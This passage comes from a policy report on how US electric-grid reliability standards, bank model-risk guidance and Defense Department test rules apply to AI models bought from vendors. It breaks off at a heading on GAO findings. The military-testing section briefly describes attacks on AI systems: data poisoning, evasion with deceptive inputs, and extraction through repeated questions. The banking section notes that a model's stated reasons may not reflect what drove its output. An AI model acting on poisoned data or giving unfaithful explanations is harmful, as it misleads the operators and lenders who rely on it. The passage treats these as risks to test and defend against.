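The standards also apply to sending protected information to a hosted model. *BCSI in the Cloud* (Faulhefer, 2026) treats cloud storage of such information as possible under CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3 at every impact level. According to *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, most utilities have held back because they lack solid guidance on what documentation the software provider must supply. They have some reason for caution, since RTO Insider reports that FERC's audits identified third-party cloud services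 as a continuing security risk.

Order No. 919 changes little for the hosted model. It deals with virtualization, which lets several virtual machines, or software versions of a computer, share the same physical hardware. The 11 revised standards cover virtual machines and their shared infrastructure, so a utility could run the summarizer on its own servers alongside other control-room systems, under rules written for that arrangement. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment as well, but FERC declined because the subject was outside the proceeding. Utilities can adopt the revised standards early on any of three dates, the first of which was in late November 2026.

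The order also changes what happens when equipment cannot meet a requirement. Currently, a utility must apply for an exception. Under the new versions, it can decide for itself that a system cannot do something the standards require, document the limitation and put an equally effective measure in place. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, and a utility could be tempted to describe its AI software that way if the software doesn't support a particular control. FERC accepted the change but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect reports on each exception and submit an annual summary. The exceptions apply only to security controls.

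NERC is drafting a second set of standards, the "100-series", to address the cloud problem alongside the existing ones. Folkerth's team first tried to amend the existing standards but gave up in August 2025 because it was too difficult. The new series would set security objectives, and each utility would explain in a plan how it meets them. A utility could keep its other systems under the old rules, but any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new ones. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* says that NERC has released drafts of four of the standards for informal comment and that they don't yet bind utilities. The target for finishing the project is the end of 2027, according to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

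This is the most promising development in the grid rules for a vendor that wants to reuse its evidence. Morgan Lewis expects utilities to depend on proof that only the provider holds, and to write contracts that require the provider to keep logs, support audits and disclose changes. Under the project's terms of reference, the drafters are to consider third-party certifications. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) adds that NERC plans guidance on how utilities should check vendors' security attestations. One independent security audit of the hosted service might eventually serve dozens of utilities, and perhaps a bank. The audit would be evidence that outsiders cannot easily tamper with the service, but a utility would still need other evidence that the summaries are good.

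### Operators and their tools

The operating standards come closer to addressing the quality of advice. PER-003-2 requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators, and PER-005-2 requires them to train those operators for the tasks they perform. A utility that adds the summarizer to an operator's routine should therefore train operators to use it, but the software has no equivalent of the NERC certificate.

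Under TOP-001-6, a transmission operator must ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses live data to examine the present state of the system and what would happen if part of it failed, such as a large line. Under NERC's definition, the assessment must reflect inputs including load, generator output, outages and equipment ratings. The definition also allows a third-party service to provide the assessment, so a vendor could in principle sell it. A summary of alarms would not qualify because it doesn't calculate the effect of the next failure.

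Another standard, TOP-010-1(i), covers the quality of monitoring tools. It requires transmission operators to have procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data and of the analysis in their assessments, for showing that quality to the operator on duty, and for acting when it is poor. They also need a monitor that warns operators if the alarm processor fails. This requirement dates from a time when the typical fault was an alarm system that froze. Such a monitor would not detect the failure of a language model that omits the critical alarm but still produces fluent text every few seconds.

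The requirement on analysis quality is the closest these standards come to an accuracy rule. A utility that used an AI model for the assessment itself would have to set its own criteria for good analysis and check the analysis against them, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The requirement may not cover an alarm summary used alongside the assessment.

Suppose the summarizer leaves out a needed alarm in one of every 200 disturbances. The utility could employ certified operators, complete its assessments on time, keep perfect access records and pass every audit without anyone learning the miss rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below one in 200, the utility would have to replay about 600 independent disturbances without a miss. Many utilities may not have that many on record.

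The standards already penalize some bad outcomes, whatever the cause, which is an argument for leaving the accuracy of AI tools to the utility. TOP-001-6, for example, forbids a transmission operator to exceed the most critical operating limits for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes. A utility whose tool misleads its operators therefore has a strong reason to fix or remove it. This incentive works when a tool is often wrong but works badly for rare errors, because the first serious one may also be the first that anyone notices.

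### Advice from NERC and CISA

NERC discussed AI in the control room in a November 2024 white paper on real-time system operations. It focused on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as forecasting demand, and said the human operator should have the final say. It left out cloud services and the supply chain, which are the first concerns with a hosted general-purpose model. The white paper is not binding, and it predates most of the tools that vendors now offer to utilities.

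The fullest government advice since then is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security center and several partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The four principles are to understand AI and its particular risks, consider whether it suits the intended use, establish governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The document warns against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology. Unlike the CIP standards, it treats a model's unreliability as a risk even when no one attacks the model. But it is voluntary, and a utility that ignored it would not violate any NERC standard.

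On December 1, 2026, the Department of Energy published more voluntary guidance, a cloud cybersecurity profile for the energy sector. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* notes that the department's profile mentions the CIP standards only once.

### Trials in and around the control room

The closest real counterpart to the summarizer is aLLarMa, an application from EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes how a user types a request in plain English, such as one for all voltage alarms, and gets back a diagram of the relevant equipment, a table of results and an explanation by a language model. A utility can run aLLarMa on its own server with an open-weight model and no internet connection, or in a private cloud connected to a leading commercial model. Running it on the utility's own server avoids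 most of the difficulties with hosted services. The latest version also suggests basic actions, which moves it from describing the grid toward advising on it.

EPRI says that the design keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". The presentation supports this claim with screenshots, but gives no error rate, count of missed alarms or comparison of operators working with and without the tool. Keeping the data separate may well stop the model from inventing rows in the table, but the model could still misunderstand a question and retrieve the wrong alarms, or explain the right ones badly. EPRI has put a public demonstration online, so a utility could begin to measure these errors itself.

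EPRI did rank AI models by accuracy in a competition that used data from the Irish power system. The models decided which power plants to switch on and when. These schedules are easier to score than alarm summaries because conventional software can calculate a reference answer, much as it could for the Collins cruise-level network.

Grid operators have been interested in AI but careful. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, expects machine learning to give control-room staff faster insights and recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, was more guarded, writing in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential would not be realized overnight. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the national laboratory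 NLR, lists a "reluctance to simplify" among the habits of a reliable organization. That standard is difficult to apply to a tool whose purpose is to reduce several hundred alarms to a few lines.

### Is an AI standard on the way?

NERC has no standard specifically for AI in grid operations. Its draft plan lists AI tools, along with cloud technology and data centers, as a main focus of its work over the next three years. But none of the nine projects NERC intends to finish before changing its drafting process in 2027 is about AI in the control room. Most first ballots on draft standards fail, so a project started next year would probably take several years to produce a binding rule.

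NERC's planning documents also treat AI mainly as a security problem. For its roadmap on the CIP standards, NERC surveyed the industry about 21 emerging risks and received 88 responses. Buchanan reports that supply chain attacks ranked first, compromise of cloud environments eighth and attacks on AI tools 18th. The list doesn't include errors by an AI tool that nobody has attacked.

The fastest-moving AI rules concern electricity demand. In November 2026, NERC submitted reliability requirements for data centers and other large computing sites to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the proposed threshold as 50 megawatts, for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The draft definition, reproduced in PJM (2026), expressly includes sites for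 training and deploying AI. If FERC approves the package, an AI vendor that owns a large enough data center could have to register with NERC for the first time. Its duties would concern the data center's effect on the grid, and the utility would remain responsible for the alarm summaries the vendor's model produces.

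## What do US bank supervisors expect of a model bought from a vendor?

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans, set reserves and detect fraud, and a bad model can lose money for years before anyone notices. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call this model risk, which they define as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. They set out a method for controlling it in SR 11-7 in 2011 and rewrote that guidance in April 2026. The method addresses how often the tool is wrong, which the NERC standards leave to the utility. But the 2026 version excludes the language model that drafts credit assessments in the four-customer example, so a bank that buys one has to look elsewhere for its obligations.

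### The method that SR 11-7 set

SR 11-7 traced model risk to fundamental errors in a model and to the misuse of a sound one. A bank might misuse a model built on loans to large manufacturers, for example, by applying it to a chain of restaurants. The main safeguard was validation, which had three parts.

Reviewers first evaluated the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its theory, assumptions and data, and the developers' own test results. With a conventional default model, which estimates a borrower's chance of failing to repay, they could read the formula, confirm that the estimated risk rose with debt, and check that the data included some bad years. Ongoing monitoring then tracked whether the model still worked as customers and markets changed. Outcomes analysis, the third part of the review, compared predictions with results, often through back-testing, which means running a model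 on past cases with known outcomes. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, about 20 should default. Forty defaults would suggest that the model was wrong or that the economy had changed in a way the model didn't capture.

All three parts rested on the principle of "effective challenge", or critical analysis by informed people who are independent of the developers and can get the model changed. SR 11-7 said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A developer whose bonus depends on launching a model is a poor judge of it, and a junior analyst who finds a flaw achieves little if the head of lending can ignore the finding. Many large banks therefore set up separate validation teams with the authority to block a model. The 2026 guidance keeps the principle and much the same criteria for the people who apply it.

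Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to apply the same principles to bought models as to models built in-house. A bank had to obtain test results and evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, monitor the product against the bank's own outcomes, and plan for the vendor's withdrawal. Outcomes analysis is especially useful for bought models because, unlike the process evidence in DO-178C, it doesn't require the bank to know how the vendor built them.

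### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it addresses | All sizes | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of "model" | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only a complex method of this kind; simple arithmetic and rule-based software don't count |
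| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how much it changes |
| Departure from the guidance | Examiners could criticize the bank | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls this a shift toward more flexibility, with streamlined expectations for validating vendors' models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that broad principles have replaced the detailed duties of boards, senior managers and internal auditors. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The head of the American Bankers Association called the updates necessary and practical, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

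The new guidance scales the work to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business relies on its output. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial. A model that influences billions of dollars in lending needs much closer oversight.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, including a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

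The credit-drafting tool might have fallen outside the definition anyway, because it produces prose rather than a quantitative estimate. But suppose it also reads each borrower's accounts and passes the debt figure to the bank's conventional default model. The guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of that model's risk, so the default model's validators would have good reason to ask how often the language model misreads a balance sheet.

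### What still binds the bank

The agencies can still act on unsafe or unsound practices. Under their safety-and-soundness standards, a bank should consider a borrower's overall financial condition before committing to lend. If loan officers signed AI drafts without reading the borrower's accounts, examiners could object to the lending without citing any guidance on models.

Supervisors' readiness to object is in dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

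The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk covers the purchase itself. It applies to planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination. On September 11, 2026, the agencies proposed a shorter, less prescriptive replacement. Comments are open until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 text stays in place until the agencies finish the new one. Neither version is binding. However, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

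Parts of the proposal suit an AI vendor well. If a financial technology supplier refuses onsite visits or cannot share some information, the bank may decide whether other factors compensate. Banks may also assess suppliers through a consortium or use the results of outside auditors, so one audit of a vendor could inform many banks. But Morrison Foerster notes that the proposal omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations. A mid-sized bank asking a large AI company for test data could therefore no longer argue that its regulators suggest asking. The agencies themselves complain that the companies running banks' core systems sometimes offer little transparency, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026).

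Fair-lending law is firmer, and it covers business loans as well as consumer loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate based on traits such as race, sex, religion, national origin or age. Since 2025, federal agencies have pulled back from cases based only on unequal outcomes, but a lender still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected trait, even if the difference came from a vendor's model. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a business that is refused credit can usually obtain the specific reasons, though a larger one may have to ask for them in writing. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered. If the bank used the same tool for consumer loans, it would have further duties, such as those under the Fair Credit Reporting Act when a credit report contributed to a refusal.

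### The promised request for information

When the agencies excluded generative AI in April, the OCC said that they would issue a request for information "in the near future". The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned in June, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. They have said only that it will cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. An earlier request, described in RegReport's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021), covered how institutions used AI, how they governed it and what difficulties they had. A request for information imposes no rules, and any guidance based on the answers would come later.

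On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the name it now uses for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) says that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers other AI, and lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and human oversight. It suggests judging a use by its possible consequences rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

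The credit-drafting tool falls between those two examples because it only writes drafts, but those drafts influence who gets a loan. An examiner would therefore need to know how much the loan officers rely on the drafts. If the officers rewrite every draft from the accounts, the tool is close to the drafting assistant in the OCC's example. It has much more influence over lending if they approve 98 percent of the drafts unchanged after a two-minute read.

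Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that treats some model risk principles as instructive for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to a model that gives varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The wording is permissive throughout, and the OCC states that the framework creates no expectations for banks. The framework applies only to OCC examiners, who supervise national banks and federal savings associations.

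State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. A bank using generative AI for credit should therefore expect questions, even though no federal document defines a good answer.

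### Testing the credit tool from outside

The bank in the example can't see the vendor's weights or training data, but it can test the model on its own old loan files. It has thousands of these, and the vendor has probably never seen most of them. Its analysts could take 400, agree on the correct value of 20 important figures in each, and compare those values with the model's drafts. If the model got 40 of the 8,000 figures wrong, its error rate would be 0.5 percent per figure, but with errors spread at random, almost one draft in ten would contain at least one wrong figure. The team should also record which figures were wrong, since a missed loan guarantee matters far more than a misstated founding date.

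Loan analysts also make mistakes, so the bank should compare the model's benchmark results with assessments that some analysts draft from the same files without it. The bank should also plant errors in a sample of AI drafts and count how many the loan officers catch. A model with a 0.5 percent error rate may be acceptable if officers catch most of its errors, but it is a poor choice if they have stopped checking for them.

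Back-testing is harder because a page of prose can't be right or wrong the way a default probability can. The bank would first have to require a measurable output from the model, such as a risk grade or a yes-or-no warning. Suppose it tested warnings on 1,000 past loans, and the model flagged 14 of the 20 that later defaulted. The estimated detection rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. The bank would also have to count the warnings on sound loans, since a model that flagged every borrower would catch all 20 defaults.

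Tests on old loans may also overstate a language model's accuracy. If its training data run to 2026, its predictions for loans made in 2022 can draw on what later happened to interest rates, office property or even the borrower. Removing names and dates helps, but the accounts may still reveal the period. Testing on loans made after the training data end avoids the problem, but the bank must then wait years for enough defaults, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

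Stability is quicker to measure. The bank can give the model the same file twice, reword the instructions or change the order of the documents, none of which should affect the grade. To check for fair lending, the bank can change only the owner's name, to one that suggests a different sex or ethnic background, and compare the drafts. If the change lowered the grade in 30 of 500 files and raised it in five, the bank would have strong evidence of different treatment without knowing anything about the training data. A split at least that uneven would occur about once in 45,000 trials if changes in either direction were equally likely. A clean result would be weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the model might still respond to an address, a school or a type of business that the test did not change.

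Outside testing isn't enough to assess a model's conceptual soundness. SR 26-2 says that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical than a theoretical review for some models. These alternatives would help with a language model if the guidance applied to it. But the guidance also recommends understanding the vendor's development data, which the bank can't do from outputs alone. It can't tell whether the training data contained many accounts from businesses like its borrowers, or whether the model has a rare fault that none of the test files triggered.

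The model's own explanations don't fill this gap. If the bank asks why a draft recommends refusing a loan, the model will generate a plausible reason, but that reason may not describe what led to the recommendation. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because Regulation B requires the actual reasons for a refusal. It is safer for the loan officer to decide from facts the officer has checked and to record those facts as the reasons, although the tool then saves less time.

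Effective challenge is also more limited when a vendor owns the model. The bank's validation team can rewrite the prompt, restrict the tool to smaller loans or stop its use, but it can't correct the model's weights. Whether the vendor will correct them depends on the contract and the bank's bargaining power.

### Sensible restraint, or a gap?

The case for the exclusion starts with the OCC's statement, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), that industry approaches to validating advanced AI are still evolving. Detailed guidance issued in April might have required banks to use tests that were out of date by December, or to apply methods designed for default probabilities to models that generate text. The agencies can learn from examinations first, and The Financial Express reported in June that they were not yet being prescriptive.

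*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, says that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about AI for themselves, especially those about agentic systems. Oddly, at a large bank, the guidance covers a scoring formula with a dozen variables but not a language model with billions of weights that helps decide the same loan. A bank could therefore reduce the formal scrutiny of a task by moving it from the formula to the language model, though the bank's general duties would remain.

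Restraint was reasonable in April as a temporary measure, but it becomes harder to defend as banks use the technology for more important work. According to Goodwin, the OCC itself expects that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions". The November framework partly fills the gap for examiners, but banks still have no agreed standard for what evidence is adequate to show an examiner or demand from a vendor.

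The United Kingdom's model risk principles have a wider scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them in 2023 as SS1/23, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Their definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7 but expressly includes qualitative output, and nothing in it excludes generative AI, so a drafted credit assessment can count as a model's output. For bought models, the PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, and to check performance against the bank's own outcomes. A British bank can't see inside a vendor's model any better than an American one can, so it would have to run much the same tests, but its supervisor would expect it to run them.

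## How does the US military test AI before and after it is fielded?

Unlike a bank, the Department of Defense can require a vendor to provide access to a model's weights and training data as a condition of purchase. It also tests whole systems with the people who will use them, sometimes while others try to make the systems fail. For the AI it covers, the department's test manual requires more evidence than the banking guidance or the grid standards. But the manual excludes generative AI, and since January 2026 the department's leaders have pressed to get the newest commercial models to users within weeks.

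### Who tests and who decides

Contractors and government staff carry out developmental testing before initial production or deployment to show engineers where a design falls short. Only the government conducts operational testing, which comes before full-rate production or deployment and determines whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also describes live-fire testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). This testing examines how well a system survives attack and, for a weapon, how lethal it is.

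For the fuel planner in the four-customer example, a developmental test might replay last year's deliveries and compare the model's plans with what the units actually needed. In an operational test, supply officers would use the planner during an exercise in which radios fail and other soldiers play an enemy that has just destroyed a bridge.

The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing, and by law must approve the operational test plans of major programs. The armed services run the tests through organizations such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

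The decision to buy the system belongs to the milestone decision authority, the official who approves a program's move to its next stage, and not to any of these testers. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the general instruction that the AI manual supplements, calls for the under secretary for acquisition to consider the test reports when acting as decision authority. A bad report therefore makes approval harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, whereas an aircraft maker that cannot show compliance gets no certificate.

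The instruction requires operational testers who reuse contractors' test results to use a formal scoring process to decide which results are good enough. They must also review data they have accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. A vendor's test results can therefore become less useful when the vendor updates the model.

### Four kinds of data

In its manual on testing AI, the Department of Defense separates the data for a model into four sets.

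| Dataset | What it is for | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning the model while it learns | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging how the model performs in operation | No |

Suppose the military commissions a network simpler than the general-purpose planner, one that predicts how much fuel each unit will burn the next day. The developer trains it on three years of fuel records and holds back a few months for tuning and a few more for testing. If all the records come from the same peacetime bases, the network could score well on the training, tuning and test data and still fail in its first winter campaign.

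The independent set is meant to expose this weakness. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in training. It can't share any cases with the other three sets. The government's testers might include a march through deep snow, a unit that reports liters instead of gallons, and a day when half the reports don't arrive. They can use real data, synthetic data or both, and they are supposed to enlarge the set over time.

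Testers withhold this test set from developers, who learn from every test they see, as the airport-sign team did from its simulated images. To keep the data from developers, each military program appoints a "trusted agent" who helps the testers build and maintain it.

Test cases are harder to keep secret when the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor could record them and use them to train the next version. To prevent this, testers would need a copy of the model on government hardware, or contract terms that bar the vendor from keeping the inputs. They would also struggle to prove that a particular case was not already in a general-purpose model's vast training text.

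Programs also have to supply short documents called data cards and model cards. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, and its intended use. A model card lists the model's intended uses, limits and measured performance under various conditions. A vendor could write much of a model card once for all its customers, but the military would still have to add results from its own scenarios.

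Each program sets its own pass mark for accuracy in its requirements, and the Department of Defense does not set one for all programs. Testers must also define what counts as enough testing. They might measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or whether the tests include the combinations of conditions that occur in operations.

Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual suggests, helps with such combinations. If the fuel network's error depends on terrain, weather, load and road damage, each with three settings, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of settings. Those tests would catch an error that always occurs on steep roads in snow, but could miss one that occurs only when the truck is also overloaded.

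### The users and the enemy

The manual's whole-system tests cover users as well as software. Testers assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. They also assess whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. For instance, testers could give supply officers a plan that sends trucks over a collapsed bridge and count how many officers notice.

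Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data that a model learns from, perhaps by slowly inflating one unit's fuel reports until the network sends trucks to the wrong place. Evasion means misleading the finished model with deceptive inputs. The manual also lists interrogation and extraction, in which an attacker gets information out of the system. Repeated questions to a fuel-planning system might reveal where fuel is going, and therefore where an attack is likely to start.

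Testing continues in the field because conditions change even if the model doesn't. If a unit replaces its trucks with hybrids, a network trained on diesel records will order too much fuel. This is data drift, a change in the inputs that makes a model's training less relevant. The Department of Defense requires testers to support timely detection of drift, automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version. The program manager must also set criteria in advance for when to retest. A vendor that retires old versions from its hosted service would remove the option of returning to them.

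Much of this work depends on the contract. The program manager must make sure testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organizations also help shape the contract so that it covers items such as the trained parameters, training settings and access to the developer's computing environment. A commercial AI company may regard these as its most valuable secrets.

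Even experienced programs find it hard to decide what rights to buy. Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, finds objects in images and video. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, officials working on it had trouble determining what data and intellectual property rights they would need to keep future purchases competitive.

### What the manual leaves out

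The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which the Department of Defense considers the most mature area for these test procedures. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced techniques. This excludes large language models, which are generative AI and are usually also trained with reinforcement learning. In December 2024 the department promised to update the manual when procedures for the excluded techniques mature, but gave no date. Although the manual does not apply to generative AI, its guidance for testers includes accounting for hallucinations, defined as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

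If a program acquired the fuel planner as a military system, the general instruction would still apply despite the exclusion, including its requirement for testing with trained operators in realistic conditions. The AI-specific duties, such as the secret test data, the model card and the poisoning tests, would not apply. The program should still adopt them voluntarily, because an enemy would have strong reason to deceive the planner.

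### The January 2026 strategy: new models within 30 days

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. In a strategy memo issued under the department's newer name, Department of War (2026), he told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange with vendors to have the latest models ready to deploy within 30 days of public release. The memo also makes speed of delivery a primary criterion for buying models. It sets no test that a model must pass during those 30 days.

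Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department must eliminate blockers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't set by statute. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive many of its procedures, but it could not waive the operational testing that the law requires of major programs. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

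There is a reasonable case for speed, since old models also have faults and newer ones may fix them. The memo also calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from users in days instead of years. GAO has also criticized the department for slow, linear development, and found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capabilities. But its remedy is to involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles. GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines in December 2025, and the department fully agreed with seven.

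Some of the manual's tests could fit into 30 days. A computer could run a new model through thousands of secret cases in a day or two, and testers are already supposed to automate as much as they can. An exercise with supply officers and a simulated enemy takes far longer to arrange. A program might therefore rerun the automated tests for every release and repeat the exercise only when the scores changed. This is a sensible compromise, but if the new model explains its plans more persuasively, officers may check them less carefully, and the automated scores wouldn't show it.

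The department will also base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but a convenient tool could be popular even if it is often wrong. Mission impact is the better measure if someone traces bad outcomes back to the model.

In the same memo, Hegseth gave the acquisition office 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The contract language removes a vendor's restrictions on, say, target selection, but provides no evidence that the model selects targets well.

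### GenAI.mil and the limits of a security approval

In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial generative models. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the platform is meant for the department's 3 million personnel. In the January memo, Hegseth made it one of seven priority projects and said it should offer leading models at all classification levels.

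When the department opened the platform, it announced that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, a security level for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified data. To reach this level, a provider has to satisfy the department on requirements such as who can access the data and how the service separates them from other customers' data. The certification supports the claim that outsiders can't easily read what a soldier types into the system.

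A model could satisfy every security control and still give wrong answers. For example, it could read a request for 10,000 gallons of fuel as 10,000 liters, which would leave the unit with about a quarter of what it needs. To find out how often such errors happen, testers would have to give the model many realistic requests and check the results.

The manual excludes generative AI, so it did not require such a test of GenAI.mil. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", but these were due in April 2026, four months after GenAI.mil launched. They also address whether ideological tuning stops a model from giving truthful answers, so a model could pass them and still be poor at logistics.

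A security approval and some user training may well be enough for drafting emails or summarizing a public document. But an officer who uses the platform to draft emails can also ask it to check a fuel plan. Three million people will find more uses than any test team could list, so the department would need to decide which uses require their own tests before people rely on the answers.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

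President Trump set a policy for AI across the military and intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026. Like Hegseth's strategy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for fast adoption of frontier models. It also requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure qualities such as integrity and reliability.

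The definitions are useful but contain no numbers. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including conditions it was not intended for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A military program would still have to decide how often a fuel planner could fail and still count as reliable.

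The memorandum is much more specific about control. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. Companies must also be unable to make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to one year.

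Under these rules, a vendor running a hosted service could no longer replace the model behind the fuel planner overnight, as it might for an ordinary business customer. This would make testing more meaningful, because the model in use would be the one the testers examined. But to meet the 30-day target as well, someone in government would have to assess and approve new versions quickly, perhaps every month.

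The rules also remove a possible safeguard, because a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault could warn the military but could not switch the system off. The military manual calls for ways to disengage a system that misbehaves, and the memorandum requires that the government alone control them. The government therefore needs staff who can recognize a fault and know when to step in.

Trump also set deadlines, the first of which was September 3 for a revised Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and includes guidelines to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. Its best-known rule is that people must be able to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. The directive would not apply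 to the fuel planner, which is not a weapon.

The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline.

The second deadline matters more for a general-purpose model. It required the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security by October 3. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods, and the agencies will publish them only "where appropriate". Some may be classified. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the agencies met the deadline, and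 vendors can't prepare their evidence to fit methods they haven't seen.

If the methods cover generative AI, they could fill the largest gap in the military's test rules. The White House also asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, subject to funding. A shared range would let several programs test the same model under simulated attack instead of each building its own facility.

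### GAO's findings in 2026

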